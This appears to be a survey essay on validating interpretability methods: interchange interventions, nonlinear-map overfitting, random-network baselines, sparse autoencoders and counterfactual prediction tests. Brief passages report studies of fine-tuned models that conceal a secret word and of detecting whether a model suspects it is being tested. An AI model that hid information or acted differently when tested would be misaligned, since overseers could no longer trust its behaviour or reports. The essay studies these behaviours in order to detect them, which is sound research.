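Interchange interventions are a more demanding test than causal scrubbing because they include swaps that should change the output. But the researcher must first specify where in the network each part of the hypothesis is located. Researchers usually search for the locations that give the best score, so the locations are fitted to data.

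### One swap, worked by hand

These tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction, in which a hypothesis is an algorithm with named intermediate variables. A researcher runs the algorithm and the network on one input, the base. In the algorithm, the researcher replaces one variable with the value it takes on another input, the source, and makes the matching replacement inside the network. If the two always give the same output after such replacements, the network implements the algorithm.

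*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The hypothesis is that the network computes whether the first pair matches (V₁) and whether the second pair matches (V₂), then checks whether V₁ and V₂ are equal.

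| Run | Objects | V₁ | V₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A, A, B, B | match | match | yes |
| Source | C, D, E, F | no match | no match | yes |
| Base with V₁ from the source | A, A, B, B | no match | match | no |

To test the hypothesis, the researcher takes the part of the source's activation that supposedly holds V₁ and patches it into the base. The network should then answer "no", even though it answers "yes" to each input on its own. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps that give the output the algorithm predicts. Guessing would score about 50% on this task.

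A network doesn't have to store each variable in its own set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that computes "and" for two bits. Its two hidden neurons hold the bits rotated by 20 degrees. If the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), replacing the base's first bit with the source's should change the answer from "no" to "yes". Replacing the first neuron's value leaves the answer at "no", but the swap works after the researcher undoes the rotation.

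Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a suitable rotation automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of coordinates, k, that will hold a variable. If b and s are the activations on the base and the source, the swapped activation is

h = R⁻¹(first k coordinates of Rs, remaining coordinates of Rb),

where R is the rotation. Gradient descent adjusts R until the network's output after each swap matches the algorithm's prediction as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher can then measure IIA on pairs of inputs that played no part in the search.

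In a small network trained on hierarchical equality, DAS reached an IIA of up to 100% in the first layer, while the best groups of neurons reached 73%. These are training scores from the best of three runs. For a rival hypothesis, that the network only stores the first object, the IIA from DAS stayed near 50%, so the search could not make every hypothesis fit.

A perfect score can still be misinterpreted. Geiger and colleagues also studied a BERT model that judges whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word. They found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for the variable "the first word entails the second". But a second search divided that subspace into parts that held the two words themselves, with an IIA of up to 98%. Swapping both words also swaps any relation between them, so the subspace could score 100% even if the network had not yet computed that relation.

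### A map that does all the work

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. Researchers could use any invertible map that turns activations into new coordinates and back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

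1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second one, if we ignore rounding.

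The idea of the proof is to build a lookup table. We number all the inputs, and the map sends each activation to a code that repeats its input's number in three coordinates, which stand for V₁, V₂ and everything else. If the base is input 17 and the source is input 42, their codes are (17, 17, 17) and (42, 42, 42). Replacing the base's V₁ with the source's gives (42, 17, 17), which identifies the input each part came from. If the algorithm outputs "no" for that combination, we define the inverse map to send this code to an unused activation that makes the network output "no". There are only countably many codes and uncountably many suitable activations, so we can do this for every code and reach an IIA of 100%.

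Here the map carries out the whole algorithm, and the network only has to output "no" when it receives an activation that represents "no". The probe that learned to add 37 and 58 likewise did the computation in place of the network. The fifth assumption is necessary because swapping an input with itself changes nothing, so the network must already give the right answer.

### High scores in untrained networks

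The theorem doesn't show that training can find such a map, and it doesn't cover networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues investigated both questions in experiments that used an invertible neural network as the map.

In a network trained on hierarchical equality, the IIA of linear maps fell sharply in the third layer, but nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly in every layer. The drop is therefore weak evidence about where the network represents its comparisons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a related theoretical point, that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where each variable is represented. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80%.

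Another experiment used networks trained to follow a known algorithm. The input is three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the second pair matches and at least one of the others does. One algorithm checks whether pairs 1 and 2 both match, checks whether pairs 2 and 3 both match, and says "yes" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether pair 2 matches, checks whether pair 1 or pair 3 matches, and says "yes" if both checks succeed. The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables. In a network trained to use the first algorithm, linear maps gave that algorithm near-perfect IIA at the second layer and gave the other algorithm about 75%. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost vanished.

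The hypothesis for the indirect-object task had one variable, which was whether the person giving something is named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested it on four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached near-perfect IIA in randomly initialised models of all four sizes. In the largest model, the most complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, including before the model began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

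### Why held-out pairs don't catch it

All these scores come from held-out data. Sutter and colleagues note that the map in their proof is a form of overfitting, but that the maps they trained generalise to unseen test data. They leave the question of why the trained maps generalise to future work.

Maps worked for the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model on the indirect-object task partly because the new test sentences reused names from training. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, they found no map that worked for this model. In the trained model, nonlinear maps still scored perfectly and linear ones reasonably well. The random model's maps had apparently relied on particular names, much as a probe can memorise a random tag for each word that recurs in the test set.

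New names would not solve the problem for hierarchical equality. Its objects are vectors drawn at random from a continuous range, so the test pairs already contained objects that were not in the maps' training data, and the maps still scored over 80% on untrained networks. The maps had probably learned to do the comparison themselves, and a map that has learned a general rule will pass on any new data where the rule holds.

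The same study also shows ordinary memorisation. For the hypothesis that the network only stores the first object, a nonlinear map trained on 1,000 examples scored above 99% on them, but one trained on 1.28 million never exceeded 55%, even on its training examples. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists for this hypothesis too, but the map network probably lacked the capacity to represent it for so many examples.

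### Simpler maps and harder tests

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. The proof then no longer applies, and in the largest Pythia model the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's skill at the task. But this restriction makes sense only if the network stores the variable linearly, and researchers often don't know whether it does. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix.

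Linear maps can also contribute to IIA themselves, since their IIA was sometimes higher than the network's accuracy on the task. Geiger and colleagues had seen a related effect when they applied DAS to random networks. DAS failed on small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because there was more random structure to search through.

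Another option is to report IIA alongside the complexity of the map, as *Pareto Probing* recommends for probe accuracy. This would have helped with Pythia, where the most complex maps had perfect IIA from the start of training and simple maps reached it only later. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, and advise researchers to judge case by case.

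Researchers can also make the intervention tests stricter. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) points out that even a perfect IIA doesn't certify an abstraction, because intermediate variables may still behave inconsistently, and that most existing methods don't test whether the parts of the network left out of the explanation are inactive. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) tests swaps in both directions between pairs of inputs, then groups inputs whose swaps succeed. The groups show where the algorithm holds and where it fails, which an average hides. This should help with hypotheses that are partly right, but the lookup table in the proof would pass every swap.

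*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses DAS with a rotation and still treats a high IIA as sufficient evidence that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis.

### Waking a dormant pathway

A swap along a single direction can also mislead, even without a nonlinear map. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden layer is h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The signal passes through h₃. The value h₁ also equals x but does not affect the output, and h₂ is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

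Suppose a researcher patches from x = 5 into x = 3 along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (3, 0, 3), so the patch adds (1, 1, 0) to the second and gives (4, 1, 3). The output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as if v carried x, because the patch turns the difference in h₁ into a change in h₂. This happens for every pair of inputs, so testing the same patch on held-out inputs could not reveal the error. Replacing both h₁ and h₂ completely does reveal it, because the activation is then (5, 0, 3) and the output stays at 3.

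Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to search an MLP block that seemed to contribute little to the published circuit for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. The block computes 3,072 numbers but writes only 768 to the rest of the network, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on the rest of the network. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead in score over the wrong name. Above 100%, the wrong name scores higher on average.

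| What they patched | Reduction |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% |
| The direction DAS found in the block | 47% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| A direction DAS found in the main activation at that layer | 141% |

Removing the part of the MLP block's direction that can't affect the output eliminated most of the effect. If the direction were genuine, this should have made little difference. The direction in the main activation passed a comparable check, keeping a reduction of 127.5%, so DAS can find directions that the model uses.

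In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They argue that a genuine representation can lie partly in directions that later layers ignore. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

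The small network lends them some support. Patching from x′ into x along a unit vector v changes its output by

(x′ − x) × (w₁ · v) × (w₂ · v), with w₁ = (1, 0, 1) and w₂ = (0, 2, 1).

The product of the last two terms is 1 for both the supposedly illusory direction and h₃. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer would exchange the roles of the two directions, so the distinction between them is artificial in this example. They answer that in a real transformer the rotation would have to mix different components, such as an MLP block and the activation it adds to.

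That answer is persuasive for the MLP block in GPT-2. Patching the whole block didn't weaken the model's preference for the right name, so the block as a whole doesn't seem to pass on the position. The block could contain two signals that normally cancel. But Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in every MLP block between two communicating components, and they doubt that all of these blocks contain cancelling signals.

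### Linking two real features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, object to maps that link two directions the model uses for unrelated purposes, though they accept that using directions the model ignores isn't wrong in itself. They tested Pythia 1B on a rule that no competent model should follow: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". Models often have one direction that separates subjects by gender and another that changes the number of the verb. A map that links them makes the difference in gender push the activation towards a plural verb.

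The map they used was only slightly more flexible than an ordinary DAS rotation, with an extra linear transformation of two coordinates. On held-out sentences, swaps made with this map strongly shifted the model towards the verbs that the false rule predicts. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can produce the same illusion under stricter conditions.

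They then tested a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers using a variable for the carried 1. If so, replacing that variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value in 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. They couldn't find this variable with rotations, but they could with the slightly richer map, and swaps made with that map worked on held-out sums.

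Several checks suggest that the model doesn't use what the map found. Removing the two dimensions involved lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although the model may compensate for their loss. Within those two dimensions, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. When the researchers ran the same analysis on subject-verb agreement, the two directions could be aligned.

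The evidence is less conclusive for carrying than for gender, because a carry does determine the tens digit, so linking the two is not absurd, whereas gender has nothing to do with the number of an English verb. The strongest evidence is that the same kind of map could also link the carry to shifts other than 10, which no sensible account of addition would predict. Like a control task for a probe, this shows how well the search can do with a hypothesis that is certainly false.

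## Would the same analysis find something in a random network?

Researchers can keep the hypothesis and run the analysis on a random network, which has learned nothing, instead of testing a hypothesis that is certainly false. If the analysis works just as well on the random network, its success on the trained network is not evidence that it found something the network learned.

### A dead salmon and an untrained BERT

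*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment on a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The researchers showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in each of 8,064 voxels (small blocks of the scanned volume). The difference was significant at the 0.001 level in 16 voxels, and several of these formed a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity.

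At that level, about eight of 8,064 tests should pass by chance. Neighbouring voxels have similar values, partly because the researchers smoothed the images, so voxels that pass by chance tend to cluster, and finding 16 is not surprising. Bennett and colleagues then applied two standard corrections. One limits the chance of any false positive across all the tests, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. Neither left any active voxels, even with the limit relaxed from 5% to 25%. In a later journal version, Bennett and colleagues reported that about a quarter of the 2008 brain-imaging studies in *NeuroImage*, a leading journal, had made no such correction.

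In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a language model, with random weights and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. Several principal components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe did better than chance at predicting the sentiment of sentences it hadn't been trained on.

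These two results may have different causes. Activations for 300 sentences have at most 299 principal components, and if someone tested them all at the 5% level, about 15 would pass by luck. Correcting for the number of tests would remove most of those, but it would have little effect on the probe's result, which probably isn't luck. A random network gives "dull" and "wonderful" different starting vectors, and gives each word the same starting vector wherever it occurs. A sentence's average activation therefore depends on its words, and a probe can learn which words go with praise. That relationship also holds in new reviews, so only a comparison with a random network can show that the probe would have succeeded without training the network.

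A similar problem had already appeared in saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a model's prediction. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised a model's weights and showed that these maps could still look plausible.

### The best of 390 probes

Luck is harder to rule out when a researcher makes many attempts. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers and 15 token positions, which makes 390 probes, and tests each one on 100 examples, half of them positive. If the probes are useless, each has an expected accuracy of 50% with a standard error of

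√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05.

If their errors are independent, the best of the 390 should score about three standard errors above 50%, or about 65%.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. A probe would then need to get at least 69 of the 100 examples right. Fewer probes would pass by luck, but a good probe with a true accuracy of 65% would pass less than a quarter of the time.

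In practice, probes at neighbouring layers read similar activations and make similar mistakes. If the 390 probes behaved like 30 independent ones, the best would score about 60% on average, and the Bonferroni threshold would be stricter than necessary. The researcher can avoid the problem by testing the best probe on 100 new examples, where its expected accuracy is 50% again.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

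In neuroscience, "double dipping" means using the same data to choose what to analyse and then to analyse it. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues checked all 134 brain-imaging papers that five prestigious journals published in 2008. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of them, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. The distortion may be small or affect only a side result, so they didn't conclude that the main claims of all these papers were wrong.

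The bias from selecting and testing on the same data can be very large. In an experiment where people judged pictures of objects, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used all the scanning runs to select voxels that responded differently between conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones, which looks like a proper held-out test. The classifier appeared to identify both the kind of object and the question people were answering with over 90% accuracy. When they replaced the brain data with random numbers, the results were just as good.

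They repeated the analysis with voxels selected independently of the test runs. Accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the question people were answering. For the kind of object, it fell to about 75%, which was still significant. The double dipping had therefore exaggerated one real effect and produced a false one. An interpretability researcher makes the same mistake by using a whole dataset to choose a layer or a set of latents and only then splitting it into training and test data.

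Correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve this. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with a proper correction, then used the same data to compare A with B. The second comparison found a significant difference in 20 of 100 simulations, although a valid test would do so in about five. This happened because voxels at the edge of the region were more likely to be included if noise had raised their activity in condition A.

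### A test against random networks

Méloux and colleagues propose a general test for whether an explanation fits a trained network better than it would fit a random one:

1. Choose a score T for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score, T_obs.
3. Make B random versions of the network, apply the same method to each and record their scores.
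4. Calculate p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least T_obs) / (B + 1).

If two of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. The formula adds 1 to the numerator and denominator because it counts the trained network as one of the draws. If the trained network were no different from the B random ones, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, so it would reach the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for any B, but p can't be lower than 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for 100.

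A researcher who picked the best of 390 probes should run the same search in every random network and use the best score as T. This accounts for both the selection and the similarity between neighbouring probes. Testing each layer separately is less practical, because with 12 layers a Bonferroni correction would require p below about 0.004, which is impossible with only 100 random networks.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on probes for BERT, comparing the pretrained model with 100 random networks. On 1,000 film-review sentences, sentiment probes on every layer of the pretrained model did much better than guessing. No layer did significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers came closer to doing so. Probes for part-of-speech tags beat the random networks only in the middle layers, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common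 tag.

BERT's other layers may still contain information about grammar or sentiment. Méloux and colleagues note that much of the grammatical information is already available from the tokens and survives random layers. The useful quantity is how much the trained network adds. With only 1,000 sentences, the test may also have missed a modest improvement on sentiment.

### Which kind of random network?

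A network can be random in several ways, and the choice determines what a comparison can show.

| What is random | What stays the same | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | The architecture and the text | Training made a difference |
| The layers, but not the embeddings | Each token's learned starting vector | The trained layers add something |
| The axes of the activation space | All the information in the activations | Particular neurons are special |

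Méloux and colleagues used the second kind to study whether Pythia 160M represents geography. Their probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations on their names. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, far more than guessing would. After random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was clearly significant. So the model does build on its geographical information, but someone who compared the last layer only with guessing would credit the layers with knowledge that was already in the embeddings. The embeddings were also learned in training, so this comparison doesn't show that the model learned little geography.

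For the third kind, the researcher multiplies every activation by the same random rotation. This is useful for testing claims about single neurons, because the rotation mixes neurons together. Bolukbasi and colleagues made a similar comparison between BERT's neurons and random directions, and found patterns just as often in the random directions. A rotation can't test an ordinary linear probe, because a probe with weights w on activation h gives the same score as one with weights Rw on the rotated activation Rh.

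Researchers can also shuffle the labels, which tests only whether the activations have any relation to the labels. Another option is to use a partly trained network, which shows what the rest of training added. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report which comparison they used. They also note that several of these comparisons need no retraining and take no more computation than one pass over the data.

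### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on three random versions of each model. The first version was the network before training. For the second, the researchers replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and for the third they did the same but kept the learned embeddings. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing, which tests whether a description predicts the tokens on which the latent fires.

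The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks did relatively worse in the smallest ones. A control that used the trained network but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance. This suggests that a consistent vector for each token is enough for a high score, even if the rest of the network is random.

The latents themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens in its top excerpts, using the entropy

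H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the total activation that falls on token t. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. In the random networks, it was usually lower and didn't rise in this way.

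In the LessWrong discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that this explains the similar scores, because "fires on this token" is the easiest kind of description to get right. The discussion also quotes an earlier check by Anthropic, which trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. The SAE produced many single-token latents, plus others that fired on seemingly arbitrary pieces of code or LaTeX and had no sensible description. Anthropic concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does. The two studies are compatible, since an average score can hide a difference that is obvious from the latents.

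Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why SAEs work on random networks. First, random layers may preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary D, so that x = Dz and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying x by any matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse z, but the directions are now those of WD. Second, random layers may create sparse structure. When the researchers passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, an SAE could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely as it could for structured input. They leave open which reason matters more in transformers.

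### Partly random autoencoders

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained network and randomises part of the SAE instead. In the first version, the directions are random and stay fixed while training adjusts the encoder. In the second, the encoder is random and stays fixed while training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the directions. In the third, training adjusts everything, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

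The summary results in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* look bad for SAEs because partly random versions scored about as well as fully trained ones. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the results for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B show that the probing and editing figures come from different partly random versions.

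| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Causal editing means changing one fact without disturbing others. For example, replacing some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" should make the model output "Japan" as the country but still output "French" as the language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The SAE with random directions therefore did little better than no edit. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the similar scores there are weak evidence about whether trained SAEs beat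 random ones.

The version that matched the trained SAE on editing is also much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to something useful learned in training, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. A partial match may be enough to edit a fact, even though, as the paper correctly calculates, such an SAE has almost no chance of closely matching any given meaningful direction. Stricter limits are more informative. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, though even this limit allows a similarity of 0.31 to a learned direction.

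The interpretability scores have a similar weakness because they depend on which text makes a latent fire, which the encoder determines. In two of the three versions, training could adjust the encoder freely. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so descriptions get worse when the firing pattern is random.

The probing result is harder to dismiss, because random directions achieved nearly nine tenths of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5, and a random encoder more than six tenths. The paper attributes this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 latents are bound to correlate with any concept by chance. Correlations that are pure luck would disappear on new text, but among so many random latents, some will also partly match real differences between topics, and those correlations would persist. A single latent that predicts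 a topic is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has isolated a concept.

Across two Gemma layers and one Llama layer, the fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. The tests used only three random seeds for each version. With three random draws, the test that Méloux and colleagues propose cannot give a p-value below 0.25, so the paper used t-tests, which make stronger assumptions about how scores vary. More draws would take a lot of compute, because each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one GPU.

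The paper's synthetic data provide more direct evidence because the true features are known. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. In the more realistic setting, some features occurred about once in 16 samples and others about once in 300,000. Three SAE designs recovered 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common, while a TopK SAE recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none. Uneven frequency therefore reduces recovery even for the best design. This matters for safety because a feature that indicates dangerous behaviour may rarely occur in the training text.

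### When a positive result is no mistake

The comparison with a dead salmon is imperfect because a random network does process the text, whereas a dead salmon can't see photographs. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that such a network performs a simple kind of computation by preserving or strengthening structure in its input, and that an SAE might describe this correctly. If a latent in a random network fires only on the word "span", it is correct to say so, but it would be a mistake to present the latent as something the network had learned.

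Whether a positive result in a random network undermines a claim therefore depends on the claim. "Sentiment can be decoded from these activations" is true of both the random and the trained BERT. "Training taught BERT to represent sentiment" requires a comparison between the two. "BERT uses this direction to judge sentiment" requires an intervention, and an equally good decoding result in a random network doesn't refute it, because a trained network may well use word information that a random one only carries. The high IIA that flexible maps reached in untrained networks does undermine claims based on such maps, because the map supplied the algorithm.

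Random weights are only one possible baseline. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) recommends testing a proposed discovery against a benchmark model that already includes what is known. Rubinov estimates that more than 3,000 network neuroscience studies in the previous decade had presented existing knowledge as new discovery through circular reasoning. For a language model, such a benchmark might include word counts, the position of each token and the learned embeddings. An explanation would then have to explain something that these do not.

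Méloux and colleagues themselves describe beating a random network as a very low bar. Training may make it easier to tell questions from commands, so the probe that mostly detected questions could do better on the trained network than on any random one and still not detect danger.

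## Do explanations help predict what a model does in new cases?

An explanation can fit the data and beat random networks but still fail on new cases. A stricter test is to use the explanation to predict what the model will do after a change nobody has tried, because a researcher can't adjust the explanation to match a result that doesn't exist yet. The predictions must also be better than those of someone without the explanation. If a careful reader of the prompt predicts correctly 80% of the time both before and after reading the explanation, it hasn't improved the predictions. Researchers call an explanation's usefulness for such predictions counterfactual simulatability.

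### Finding behaviour to explain

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a system called CHIVE to run this test on behaviour that nobody had planted. It has four steps:

1. A target model gives 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time.
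3. Opus then works as an agent. It proposes causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and collects 30 new responses per edit. Another model applies the same yes-or-no question to every response, which gives the rate of the behaviour before and after the edit.
4. Opus scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and the researchers discard investigations with low scores.

In one case, the prompt asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma treated max as the upper limit, evidently misled by the parameter names. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only one of 30 responses. With the names "upper" and "lower", it made the mistake 57% of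 the time. Removing the rest of the script made little difference.

The researchers base the claims only on the measured results, since the agent's written explanations may be wrong. Each claim is that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. It counts as true if the rate changed by 50 points or more and false if it changed by 15 or less. The researchers drop the cases in between, where chance matters more. With 30 responses for each rate, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 points. The false claims are hard to spot because each comes from an edit that the agent thought was worth trying.

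### Three tools that describe activations

The researchers used these claims to test three tools. One was SAEs, whose latents had given little advantage over ordinary probes on new data. The other two describe activations in plain language.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on the activations of ordinary models, then tested them on fine-tuned models that concealed information. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On three of four tasks, oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind. They also often guessed when they had little evidence.

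A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models, one that describes an activation in words and one that rebuilds the activation from the description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained the two together to rebuild activations accurately, and the rebuilt activations explained 60% to 80% of the variance. On five tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on a classification test). The descriptions also contained many false statements about the model's input text, and training did not reduce these.

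Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made two predictions in advance, though about the descriptions NLAs produce rather than the model's behavior. If NLAs can detect that a model suspects it is being tested, their descriptions should mention this more often for safety tests than for real use, and less often after someone makes the test prompts more realistic. Both predictions held, although several of the differences in the second comparison were within the noise.

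### No gain over reading the transcript

In the CHIVE test, a predictor model reads a transcript and a claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. When it has a tool, it can also send the tool up to five queries about the target model's activations. The table gives AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
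|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help when the target was Qwen3 8B or when the researchers varied the number of queries. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising each tool's prompts and settings didn't help either.

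The predictors did use the tools' output. With the NLA, Opus was more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. This moved the threshold without improving the ranking, so the AUROC hardly changed.

The tools usually described both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. An NLA description stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims. Some descriptions were misleading. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user hadn't named one. Gemma chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for a different function. Given only the transcript, Opus leaned towards the correct prediction that changing the default would change Gemma's choice. After seeing the NLA's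 descriptions, which mentioned famous streamers, Opus switched to the wrong prediction.

The predictors could only read activations, so the result is not evidence about methods that intervene. Editing the prompt would have given them the answer, and activation patching would have nearly done so.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

The same data was more useful for training. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues showed two Qwen models their own responses and trained them to answer yes or no to claims like those above, using about 37,000 examples for the smaller model and 40,000 for the larger. On held-out investigations, both models improved substantially and scored within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts. The same was true on prompts from an automated safety-testing tool that supplied none of the training data.

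A harder test used prompts with a planted hint, which the training data did not include. In some, the user gave an opinion about who was at fault in a dispute. Others were exam questions with a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". The model had to say whether its answer would change without the hint. The correct response was "yes" half the time, so the published error rates imply roughly these accuracies:

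| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3 8B, exam cue | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, exam cue | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, the smaller model answered "yes" almost every time and the larger one rarely did. Correcting these biases accounts for some of the gain in accuracy, but AUROC also improved.

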